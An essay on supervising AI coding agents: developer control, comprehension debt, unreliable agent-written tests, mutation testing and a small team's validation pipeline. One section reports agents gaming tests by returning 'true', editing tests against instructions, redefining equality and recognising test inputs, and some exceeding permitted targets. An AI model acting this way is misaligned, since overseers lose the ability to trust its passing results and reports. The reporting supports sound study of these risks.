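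Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 developers working with AI agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers had chosen, and surveyed 99 others for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). All had at least three years' professional experience. Eleven of the 13 controlled the design of what the agent would build, either by writing the plan or by revising the agent's draft. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time, and the typical participant gave it about two steps per prompt. In the survey, 19 people mentioned writing tests as suitable work for agents and two as unsuitable, and nobody thought agents could replace human decision-making.

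Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change, and all nine were working in areas they knew well. Three others, working in unfamiliar areas, let the agent lead the implementation and mostly watched what the program did. With so few people this may be chance, but the pattern is worrying because the developers read less of the code when they were less able to predict what would go wrong.

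The nine developers checked their agents' work carefully, yet most pull requests from agents in the public repositories had no recorded review. Both findings can be true because Huang and colleagues watched developers check their own agent's work as it appeared, while the repository data record whether anyone commented after submission. The developers also knew that researchers were watching, and the survey drew on GitHub users who had shown an interest in AI tools. Agents have improved considerably since 2025, and Huang and colleagues accept that people may now need to read fewer lines of code.

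The control looks less secure in the interviews Lyu and colleagues conducted between February and May 2026. They spoke to 20 people at 12 organisations who build software engineering agents, and then surveyed 80 more builders. Of the 20 interviewees, 18 also used such agents in their daily work. Sixteen said they now implemented things faster, and none reported a slowdown. The effort had moved to reviewing code and evaluating what agents do. One participant said a week's commits used to total a few hundred lines but now came to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "people have started to give up" reading them.

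Lyu and colleagues call the result comprehension debt, which builds up when a team accepts code before anyone can explain or safely change it. Some teams deal with it by giving bugs back to an agent and rerunning the regression tests. Only 54% of survey respondents rated this effective, the lowest score of the twelve practices in the study. Two of the highest-rated practices, at about 84% each, were writing down recurring project knowledge for agents and having agents pause to ask a person when knowledge is missing. In Sheridan's terms these are teaching and intervening, and both depend on someone having that knowledge.

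### Does supervising teach people enough to supervise?

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand code that an agent wrote for them. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, and randomly assigned them one of two tools, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited their files directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so the students using it had to write or adapt the program themselves. Then, without warning, all the students were given 12 questions about their own code and 20 minutes to extend it, with only the chatbot to help.

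Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately than students with the chatbot, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a gap of that size puts about 79% of the chatbot group above the agent group's average. The agent users did slightly better on the extension task because they started from better code. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of that code, the chatbot users did better.

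Careful review recovered some of the loss. Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by typing the next prompt. But the groups had only seven and six people, and the careful reviewers had also scored higher on a quiz before the task. They still scored below the chatbot group's average.

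The participants were students working on a small program with a model that is now old. A professional who has worked on a codebase for years starts with far more knowledge, but may also direct several agents at once. Even Osmani, an experienced engineer, merged a feature for marking favourites because its tests passed, and a couple of days later couldn't explain how it worked.

The finding applies less clearly to testers, many of whom never read the code. They know the product and its customers, so they can stop a release when a £50 order is wrongly charged for delivery, even if they don't know which line is at fault. Balepur and colleagues didn't measure this knowledge. Their result is more worrying for whoever has to repair the fault, and for teams that combine testing and repair, because a tester who is expected to fix the code has to understand it.

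### Will there still be testers?

Kirill Skrygan, the chief executive of JetBrains, predicts in *The end of manual code review?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that in two years "you would hardly find an engineering org" where people still review code manually. He expects agents built on different models to check one another's work, as they already do in some JetBrains teams, while engineers set architectural rules for the agents to follow. JetBrains sells tools for this kind of work, so he has an interest in the prediction. Most engineering leaders in Harness's survey reported line-by-line review, which is far from what he predicts, but a stated policy can change quickly if nobody has time to follow it.

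Skrygan doesn't expect human judgement to disappear. He says maintaining the rules can't be automated, and he advises experienced engineers to write down what they know. At JetBrains, one agent received contradictory instructions from two employees and told them to settle their differences before it would continue. Morris (2026) similarly argues in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* that people should build and manage the process rather than leaving agents unsupervised or inspecting every line.

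Others expect testing judgement to become more valuable. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) reports a roundtable's conclusion that verification and validation will be central, and that as agents write more of the specifications, a defining human skill will be judging whether a specification captures what users want. A good tester does something close to this when asking whether the £50 counts before or after a discount.

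These forecasts are compatible, because line-by-line reading could vanish while the demand for judgement grows. It is less clear where that judgement will come from. In the study by Huang and colleagues, 11 of the 13 developers observed and 65 of the 99 surveyed said that their existing expertise was critical to using agents well. They had presumably gained much of it by writing and debugging code themselves. Adam Tornhill, a programmer whom Fowler quotes, accepts that writing code is probably a dying skill and is betting that problem-solving and an understanding of systems will be at least as rewarding. Bainbridge's argument suggests that he may be right about his own generation but wrong about the next, which will have to supervise work it has never done.

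Other industries deliberately prepare people for rare events. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and some airport X-ray machines insert images of fictitious weapons into real scans to keep screeners alert and record what they miss. A software team could borrow both ideas by rehearsing rollbacks and occasionally planting a known fault in an agent's change to see whether the supervisor catches it. The planted faults would test the supervisor the way mutation testing tests a test suite, and the results would provide some of the data that Enoiu's taxonomy lacks.

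None of these studies was designed to count testers' jobs. Huang and colleagues surveyed mainly full-stack developers, who work on every layer of an application, and Vella surveyed software engineers. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 12 applied scientists, five managers and three infrastructure engineers, who described testing, other people's work, as one of the specialisms now merging into a single role. If they are right, companies could depend more on testing judgement and still employ fewer people with "tester" in their title, because developers would do the testing.

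## Can tests be trusted when an agent writes them?

A supervisor who no longer reads every change has to rely on tests, and agents now write many of those too. A passing result can then mislead in three ways. The agent may have changed the code or the tests only to get a pass, as agents at the software company StrongDM did when they satisfied narrow tests by returning "true". The tests may be too weak to detect a fault. Or the agent may have misunderstood what the code should do and written tests that treat the wrong behaviour as correct. These failures need different remedies, and a safeguard against weak tests can even favour a test that would fail if a bug were fixed.

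### A test that protects a bug

Suppose a shop wants to take 10% off orders of €100 or more. The agent makes the same mistake as in the free-delivery example and gives the discount only above €100, so a customer with an order of exactly €100 pays €100 instead of €90. The agent then uses its own code to work out the expected test results. It writes tests asserting that customers pay €50, €100 and €135 for orders of €50, €100 and €150. All three tests pass, with complete line and branch coverage.

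The table shows how each test fares on three versions of the code. The last row is the test the agent should have written.

| Test | Before the discount existed | The agent's code | After someone fixes the bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €50 pays €50 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| €150 pays €135 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| €100 pays €100 | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| €100 pays €90 | Fail | **Fail** | Pass |

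The assertion that €100 pays €100 is worse than no test, because it fails when a developer correctly fixes the bug. The developer then has to work out whether the fix broke something or the test was wrong. If the developer hands the failure to an agent and tells it to make the tests pass, the agent may put the bug back.

### What each safeguard adds

Mutation testing deals with weak tests. The planted faults are called mutants, and a test "kills" a mutant by failing on it. The result is a score:

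mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that a test could kill

The denominator of the mutation score leaves out equivalent mutants, which change the code but not its behaviour. If the shop counts in whole cents, "more than 10,000" and "10,001 or more" mean the same thing, so no test can tell them apart.

The agent's discount code might have four mutants. The first changes "more than €100" to "€100 or more", the second changes it to "less than €100", the third raises the threshold to €101, and the fourth takes off 20% instead of 10%. Tests at €50 and €150 reach full coverage but kill only the second and fourth mutants, for a score of 50%. Adding a test that a €100 purchase costs €100 raises the score to 75%, and adding one that a €101 purchase costs €90.90 raises it to 100%.

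But the mutant with "€100 or more" implements the correct rule. The agent's test fails on that mutant, which counts towards the mutation score, so the shop's code has perfect coverage and a perfect mutation score despite the bug. Mutation testing measures whether tests detect a change in behaviour, and it treats the current behaviour as correct.

A fail-first check runs each new test on the old code and requires it to fail there, which catches tests that don't exercise the change. It is most useful for bug fixes, because a test that passes before the fix hasn't reproduced the bug. At least one small team has adopted it. In the discount example, it would flag the wrong assertion that a €100 order costs €100, since the shop charged full price before the change. It would also flag the correct test for a €50 order, so a team can't reject every test it flags. If the agent puts all three assertions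 into one test, the €150 assertion makes that test fail on the old code, and the check accepts the whole test, including the wrong assertion.

Property-based tests replace single examples with a statement that must hold for a range of inputs, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. "Every order of €100 or more pays 90% of its total" would expose the bug, but only if the tool tries exactly €100. If it picks 100 whole-euro amounts at random between €0 and €200, it has about a 39% chance of trying €100. If it picks amounts in cents, the chance is 0.5%, so a tester should add the boundary by hand. The property also has to come from the requirement, because an agent that derives it from the code will write "more than €100".

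Properties can expose problems in the requirement itself. The reasonable-sounding property "a larger order never costs less than a smaller one" fails even on the correct code, because a €100 order costs €90 after the discount, while a €99 order still costs €99. The shop may be happy with that, but someone should decide whether it is acceptable.

Tests can catch the misunderstanding only if someone who hasn't seen the code works out the expected results from the requirement. That person would write that €100 should be reduced to €90, and the test would fail on the agent's code. They could misread the requirement too, but probably not in the same way, and any disagreement would show up as a failed test that somebody has to resolve. But they may think to test only €50 and €150, which would miss the error.

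### How often do generated tests protect faults?

When the code contains a fault, tests like the one at €100 are common. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied 145 merged pull requests from three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They treated the merged code as correct and made 60,780 versions of it, each with one small planted fault. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model could detect within eight attempts.

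For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, received the old code and the faulty new code, then wrote a test for the changed lines. It had up to six turns to get the test to pass. The researchers then ran the test on the faulty and correct versions.

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault-enforcing: passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
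| Fault-revealing: fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak: passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid: fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The proportions would be worse outside the study, because test generators usually discard any test that fails on the code they receive. They would discard every fault-revealing test in the table, along with the invalid ones. Of the tests such a tool would keep, 11% in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas protected the fault.

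However, these rates apply only to changes that contain a fault the project's tests miss. If one change in ten contained such a fault, roughly 1% to 2% of all generated tests would be fault-enforcing, which is still a lot for a project that merges thousands of generated tests.

One clue for reviewers is a test that expects the program to raise an error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests did, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, and the generated test asserted that calling the function with its default settings causes an error. A reviewer who read only that assertion would probably question it.

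Charoosaei and colleagues also planted each fault again in later versions of the project, over as many as 49 further pull requests, and reran its test. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with the fault present. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the affected code. Only seven of the 2,480 tests they followed began to detect the fault, all through crashes that later code changes exposed. The projects' own tests failed on the fault at some point in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

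Nobody was looking for these faults, so the results can't predict how long a real bug would last. They do suggest fault-enforcing tests rarely get corrected incidentally as a project grows. The faults were also artificial, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available. The researchers leave stronger models to future work, though they suspect better instruction-following could make the problem worse, since the instruction is to write a test that passes.

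The study also gives a reason to doubt one popular remedy for fault-enforcing tests. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Compound Maintainer Gates for AI Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the fail-first check, which requires new tests to fail on the old code, and a rule that new tests must kill at least 75% of mutants. But when the researchers ran the fault-enforcing tests on the code from before each pull request, only 0.2% of the comparable cases matched the old behaviour. The other 99.8% would presumably have failed on that code and so passed the check. The 75% rule doesn't help in the discount example either, because the wrong assertion is what raises the score to 75%. The briefing does ask for mutants that break a requirement, which is better than arbitrary edits to the code, but somebody still has to know which version of the code meets the requirement.

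### Does it help to hide the code?

Models write worse tests when they can see faulty code. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, gave 11 models a description of a programming task and either correct or incorrect code. With correct code, 73.9% of the generated tests were right, meaning they passed on a correct program, compared with 47.1% with incorrect code.

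The study also included 41 real bugs from open-source projects. Tests written from the corrected code detected 13.5% of them, and tests written from the buggy code detected 7.1%. These figures count a bug as detected only if every test the model wrote for that task was right. When each correct test was counted separately, the figures were 35.3% and 31.0%, a smaller gap. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

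*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found the same problem in five newer models and tested whether writing the tests in a fresh conversation would reduce it. The models wrote solutions to short programming tasks, and the study kept only faulty solutions whose faults were not easily detected. Each model then wrote tests either in the conversation that contained the faulty code, which resembles ordinary use of a coding agent, or in a fresh one that contained only the task description. Tests from the fresh conversations detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the code.

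When the models had the code, adding the task description made almost no difference, which suggests that they took their expected values mainly from the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to verify their own tests didn't solve the problem. Even deliberately vague descriptions gave better results than descriptions accompanied by the code. Average line coverage was above 94% for every model whenever it had the description, so a team that watched only coverage would have missed the problem.

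This remedy is easy to apply because the same model can write the tests, as long as it starts afresh. But the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers chose hard ones and partly because a test can be independent of the code and still check very little.

### Correct tests that notice too little

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures that weakness on whole programs. The researchers gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source command-line applications, each specification typically more than 5,000 words long. The agents had to write a complete test suite without seeing any code. The researchers first ran the suites on the real application to check that the tests were right. They then ran them on an average of 74 mutants, which are altered versions of the application that each broke one requirement.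 They also had the agents build the application from the same specification.

| Model | Mutants killed | Tests that were right | Reference tests passed by the program it built |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
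| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The best agents left things out of their tests but seldom misunderstood the specification. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep has a command that must accept several files, and one mutant ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 tested it with two. Opus missed a different mutant, which produced a script for the wrong command shell, because its test checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands.

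Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the application to experiment with raised the share of its tests that were correct from 94.4% to 98.4%, but barely changed its mutation score, which went from 37.7% to 38.1%. More computation helped the score more, raising it from 31.3% on the model's lowest reasoning setting to 46.5% on a much higher one. Combining the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini raised the share of killed mutants only from 54% to 59%, so tests written by models from different companies miss many of the same mutants.

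Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. That conclusion is probably too strong. For 73% of the mutants, exactly one test in the reference suite fails, so the faults are narrow by design, and no human testers attempted the task for comparison. But few real projects have such detailed specifications. When the researchers replaced the specifications with the developers' own documentation for 30 applications, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

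If agents forget to test things, one solution is to show them what they missed. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this on Meta's apps. It starts with a plain-language description of a concern, such as a past privacy fault. A language model adds a similar fault to the code, and the tool checks that the existing tests miss it. The model then writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

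Between October and December 2024, Meta ran the tool on 10,795 classes (units of code) from seven platforms, including WhatsApp and Instagram. It produced 4,660 usable mutants and 571 new tests. Meta would have discarded 277 of those tests if it had judged them only by whether they ran new lines of code. In trials on WhatsApp and Messenger, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

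This is a good result for Llama 3.1 70B, a model that was modest even then. Engineers found the tests worth keeping, but the result doesn't show that the tests later caught a real fault. Feeding the mutants that tests missed back to the model also works on small programs. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89% on two sets of short Java tasks.

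Meta's method suits mature code, where the existing behaviour is usually right and the aim is to stop later changes from breaking it. Every test has to pass on the current code, so the method can't reveal a bug that is already there. If Meta's tool planted the "€100 or more" mutant in the discount code, it would write a test that passes only while the bug remains. A team could avoid this by having someone write the boundary cases from the requirement before the agent starts, then using mutation testing to find what those cases leave out.

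### How often do agents game the tests?

An agent can pass even good tests by gaming them. If the tests check only that a €150 order is charged €135, an agent could write code that returns €135 for that order and gives no other order a discount. To measure how often this happens, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests in *ImpossibleBench* to contradict the written task, so that no model could pass honestly. An altered test might, for instance, require a prime-number function to answer that 7 is not prime. They told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, and counted every pass as cheating.

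GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on real GitHub projects, but 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming exercises. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input, redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true, or counted how often the test called a function and changed the answer accordingly.

The researchers tried several countermeasures:

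- **Stricter instructions.** Telling the model to stop and explain any flawed test cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of exercises, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks from real projects.
- **Hidden tests.** Cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.
- **Read-only tests.** These stopped models from editing the tests, but not from writing code that recognised them.
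- **A way to ask for help.** When models could flag a task for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate on real-project tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

Newer models seem to cheat less, though no one has published results for the latest ones on the same test. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on its own set of impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when it was told not to, which was less than any earlier model in the comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

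OpenAI also tested a related behavior, whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This test doesn't show whether a model would treat a faulty test honestly, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. In all these cases, the company that sells the model also ran the test.

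The 20% cheating rate under explicit instructions applies to problems that can't be solved honestly, which are rare in ordinary work. But tests do sometimes conflict with the instructions. The €100 test that protects the bug will do so as soon as a developer asks an agent to apply the discount correctly. So it makes sense to keep important tests where the agent can't edit them, hide some from it entirely, and give it a way to report a test it thinks is wrong.

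### Passing tests and being acceptable

Tests can also fail correct code. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the best-known measure of coding agents, gives a model a real problem from a GitHub project and runs tests on the proposed fix. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires a detail that wasn't in the task description. A test for the discount might check for the exact message "10% discount applied" and fail a program that charges the right price but words the message differently.

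Even when the tests are fair, a project may not want a change that passes them. An agent could implement the discount correctly by copying the whole pricing function into a second file. Every test would pass, but the next person to change the prices would have to find both copies. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to account for such problems. In an earlier version, described by Digital Applied (2026), an agent received a code repository and one issue to resolve. The graders ran tests the agent hadn't seen, scored the change against a list of quality criteria and checked for known bad practices. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 46.3% on the main set and 29.3% on a harder subset.

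*FrontierCode 2.0*, which Cognition released in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 earned 49.1% of the available marks, the highest result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two versions of the benchmark are different tests, so the higher score doesn't by itself show progress since June.

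## How does continuous validation decide whether a change can ship?

Agents' tests miss many faults, and even a change that passes good tests may be one the project shouldn't accept. Continuous validation tries to make up for this by replacing one human inspection with a series of automated checks before merge, before release and in production. In *Revenge of QA*, Hendrickson (2025) argued for this approach on the grounds that checking software, rather than coding it, limits how fast companies can deliver it.

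*What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes such a system in unusual detail. Cate is one of two engineers at Twill, a marketplace where members refer people they know for jobs. *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* (Cate, 2026) recounts how Twill outgrew its original no-code platform, so the team rebuilt the product with agents writing most of the code.

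The table gives the usual order of the gates, though few teams have all of them.

| Layer | What it can catch | What it costs | What a person decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification and permissions | Misread requests, changes outside the task | People's time before any code exists | What to build and what the agent may touch |
| Checks on the pull request | Broken behaviour, weak tests, banned patterns | Computing time on every attempt | Whether a risky change, such as one to the database, may go ahead |
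| Merge queue | Changes that work alone but clash | Waiting time | Which urgent change goes first |
| Staging | Faulty configuration and connections between services | A second copy of every service | Whether a feature does what users need |
| Nightly suites | Slow or rare faults, newly discovered vulnerabilities | Hours of delay before anyone knows | Which failures should stop other work |
| Release checks | Unintended visual changes, damage to stored data | A slower release | Whether to accept the differences |
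| Gradual rollout | Faults that only real use exposes | Harm to the first customers | How much harm to risk |
| Monitoring and rollback | Problems that got past everything else | Alerts, and someone to answer them | How to repair what a rollback can't |

### Before the merge

Twill's larger features start with a specification that a person reviews, ideally with sketches of the screens. The team then divides the feature into small pieces for agents and puts it behind a feature flag, a setting that turns it on or off without a new release. Cate (2026) adds in *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* that each large feature gets its own long-running Claude chat, which acts as product owner. A pull request that departs from the specification must include a justification.

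In *Is the software factory working?*, Cate (2026) explains that the agents' instructions required changes to have tests from the first day, but the agents didn't follow this rule reliably until the team made test coverage a compulsory check. The share of feature pull requests that came with their own tests rose from 62% in April to 89% in September.

Every pull request must also include evidence that its test catches the bug. Suppose an agent corrects the discount rule from "more than €100" to "€100 or more" and adds a test that a €100 order costs €90. The orchestrator, which assigns work to Twill's agents, makes the agent put the old mistake back and show that the named test fails. The agent then restores the fix and records the experiment in the pull request. An agent might report an experiment it never ran, so the merge queue also checks the claim. This is mutation testing with one well-chosen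 mutant, so it doesn't show whether the agent has understood the requirement.

The rest of the suite is large for a team of two. About 900 files of server tests run against a real database. Many teams instead use a mock, which returns prepared answers and may accept a misspelt column name that a real database would reject. About 600 examples of interface components load in a real browser, at desktop and phone width. If a change touches the web app, about 80 more tests follow a user's path through it. Tests must run at least 70% of the changed lines.

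Twill also has dozens of guards, which are rules added after a bug or a near miss. One requires every email to go through the same sending code. If that guard searched for a function by name and somebody renamed the function, it would find no violations and pass every later change, just as it would in a healthy codebase. Most of Twill's guards therefore start with a self-test to confirm that the guard can fail before anyone relies on a pass.

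Two changes can each pass every check and still break the program together. If one renames the delivery function and another adds a call to the old name, the program fails only once both are in. A merge queue lines up changes that are ready and checks them against one another before they join the main codebase. If the tests take 15 minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, it can merge at most four an hour. Testing several changes together is faster, but when a batch fails, the team has to find out which change caused the failure. At Twill, the median time a pull request stayed open rose from 1.2 hours in August to 3.5 in September. Cate attributes this partly to congestion in the merge queue and partly to database changes, which need an owner's approval and have become more common and more complex.

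### Before the release

Each merge at Twill creates a new version on staging, which has its own database, sign-in and payment systems. The team tests large features there against a written plan.

Checks that are too slow to run on every change run at night. They include performance tests, vulnerability scans of outside packages, and a comparison of the live database's structure with the structure the code requires. A race detector also looks for parts of a program that could corrupt data by using it at the same time. Running these checks at night means faults are found later. At two merges an hour, a fault merged at ten in the morning may have 30 other changes on top of it by the time a test fails at two the next morning.

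The nightly runs also evaluate Twill's AI features, whose answers vary and so can't be compared with a single expected value. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, concludes that teams can rely on such evaluations and skip trials with real users only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify and may stop being true. Random noise can also make a good evaluation look poor. In Schultzberg's example, the evaluation explains 60% of the variation in results with real users, but a simple estimate gives 24%.

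Twill starts each release by choosing an exact commit. Because merges continue around the clock, the previous night's results apply to an older version, so Twill reruns the nightly suite on the chosen commit, along with test payments through the payment company Stripe. Another tool takes a picture of every interface component and compares it with the last release. A person has to accept each release's visual changes, because the tool can detect that a button has moved but not whether the team meant to move it.

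The most careful checks protect stored data. A migration changes how a database is organised or rewrites records in it. Twill restores a backup of its production database, rehearses the migration on that copy, does a dry run on production and then applies the migration. Before it is applied, about 40 read-only queries count the rows it will affect, and a person reviews the counts. Suppose a shop wants to correct 300 orders of exactly £50 that were wrongly charged for delivery. If the count is 48,000, the reviewer can stop the migration before it alters anything. An ordinary test might well miss the mistake, because the migration would run without an error on either number of orders.

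Twill also blocks a release that would remove or rename a column the live code still reads. After the release, automated checks confirm that the chosen version is running and search the logs for errors, and a person signs in and clicks through the site. Most of the steps Cate leaves to people require knowing what the team intended or involve data that would be hard to repair.

### Releasing to a few customers first

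A company with enough traffic can give a new version to a small share of its customers and compare their results with everyone else's. If the normal error rate is 0.1%, the team should expect about 10 errors in 10,000 requests. If errors occur independently, 20 or more would occur by chance only about 0.35% of the time, so 20 errors are a good reason to stop the release. In 1,000 requests, the expected number is one, and two or more would occur by chance 26% of the time. A small company therefore learns little from releasing to 1% of its customers.

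Even after 10,000 requests, a limit of 20 errors will often miss a new version that doubles the error rate. That version will produce 20 errors on average, but fewer than 20 about 47% of the time. After 100,000 requests the doubling is clear, with around 200 errors instead of 100. But by then the fault has caused about 100 extra failures, compared with about 10 after 10,000 requests.

The team also has to avoid false alarms. If it watches 100 unrelated measures, each with a 0.35% chance of a false alarm, about 29% of healthy releases will set off at least one. Checking the same measure repeatedly as results come in also makes false alarms more likely. Uber uses a sequential likelihood ratio test, which weighs the evidence for and against a problem as it accumulates and accounts for the repeated checks. The result can trigger an automatic rollback.

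Overall figures can also hide a fault that affects only a few customers. Atlassian, whose Jira software serves many separate organisations, reports that a fixed limit on response times triggers constant alerts for customers whose service is always slow, and misses slowdowns from very fast to merely acceptable. Its engineers therefore set out to detect when service slows for a single customer or small group, even if the overall figures look fine.

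None of these methods detects a fault that produces no error. If the new version saves £50 orders as 50 pence, the server can report success every time, and the error count will stay at about 10. To find silent data corruption, the team has to check the data itself, for instance by comparing the day's orders with the payments it received. Rolling back doesn't repair the damage, because the corrupted records remain. To repair it, the team needs a backup it knows it can restore. Twill's migration rehearsals also test whether its backups can be restored.

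Some companies limit how long a fault lasts instead of how many people it reaches. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, releases to all its customers 12 to 14 times on a typical workday. Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* reports that these releases carry about 70 pull requests and lead to one to three reverts, each within the hour. Feature flags let engineers switch off one change without undoing the rest of the release.

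Spotify takes longer to release changes to its mobile app. Spotify says it releases a new version every week after a public beta, and that teams test their own features by hand on a Friday. Teams confident in their automated tests can skip the manual testing, according to ByteByteGo's *How Spotify Ships to 675 Million Users Every Week Without Breaking Things*. The new version goes to 1% of users on Tuesday and to everyone on Wednesday if nothing alarming has appeared.

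If harm is proportional to the number of customers affected and how long the fault lasts, a fault that reaches everyone for an hour does about four times as much damage as one that reaches 1% of customers for a day. A gradual release is also safer if the fault takes a long time to notice. But a company that releases hourly can deliver the repair sooner, and each release contains fewer changes to search for the cause.

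### Twill's results

The number of pull requests Twill merged rose from 31 in April to 931 in November, while the number of hotfixes stayed small. Cate defines a hotfix as an extra release on the same day for a problem too severe to wait.

| Month in 2026 | Hotfixes | Causes, where given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | 1 | |
| August (launch) | 8 | 7 defects |
| September | 1 | |
| October | 4 | 2 defects |
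| November | 4 | 1 defect, 3 urgent business changes |

In August, real users first tried the new platform and exposed what the checks had missed. In an earlier post, Cate put that month's total at "about 10", around half of them in launch week. The small difference suggests that even this simple count depends on who does it and when.

The figures show that two people can run this many checks and merge this many changes without a stream of emergencies, even though a system like this used to need its own department. They are much weaker evidence that the checks caused this. The low numbers before August come from a product that had not launched, and after a launch, faults usually become rarer anyway as the team fixes the first batch. The numbers are also small enough for luck to matter. A team that averaged three defect hotfixes a month would still have one or none in about 20% of months.

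Counting hotfixes also misses most bugs. Cate found a menu button floating in the middle of the page on phones, and the repair went out the next day, but it wasn't a hotfix by the definition above. A team that releases every day can fix many faults in the next ordinary release, so releasing often may lower the hotfix count without reducing the number of faults. The count also excludes faults that nobody has discovered.

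At Twill, feature work grew more slowly than the total number of pull requests. The total rose 24-fold between April and September, but the share that added features fell from 66% to 16%, according to Cate's classification. The number of feature pull requests therefore rose about sixfold. The share devoted to guardrails, meaning tests, guards and other checks on the agents' work, rose from 12% to 36%.

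### More changes in an older system

Spotify has far more that can go wrong, with nearly 3,000 services in production. It also had long experience with automated changes before coding agents arrived. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that it has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, most without human involvement. The number of changes it merges each month has more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

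In September, Tyson Singer, the company's head of technology, described the effects on quality in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*. He attributes them to the pace of change and says poor AI-generated code is not among the main causes. On 24 June, podcast episodes that normally appear within minutes took hours to appear. A scheduled batch job was competing with new episodes for computing power, a recent quality improvement had increased the computing power each episode needed, and a scheduling bug had cut throughput by about 10%.

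Each of those changes might have passed if tested on its own, because a test that processes one episode doesn't show whether the system can keep up with all the episodes that arrive.

Spotify has since made changes in several areas:

- **Observability.** It now monitors podcast publishing from end to end, so that it learns of a failure before the podcast's creator does. Previously, a media file could fail without alerting anyone.
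- **Rollback and timing.** An automated upgrade of an outside package passed Spotify's checks and then failed in production. The company is expanding its capacity to roll back and now schedules automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the service.
- **Capacity.** Batch jobs run at a lower priority than new uploads. After an incident in May, Spotify doubled the reserve capacity at the edge of its network, where users' requests arrive.
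- **Testing.** Spotify rebuilt its test automation so that engineers could supervise agents and spend less time on repetitive tasks. This comes from a summary of a podcast with Anthropic, which Gergely, in *The Pulse*, quotes.

Without the rule about working hours, an automated change at Spotify could reach users while the people who understood the service were asleep. Twill's agents merge changes throughout the night, but those changes wait in staging until a person releases them.

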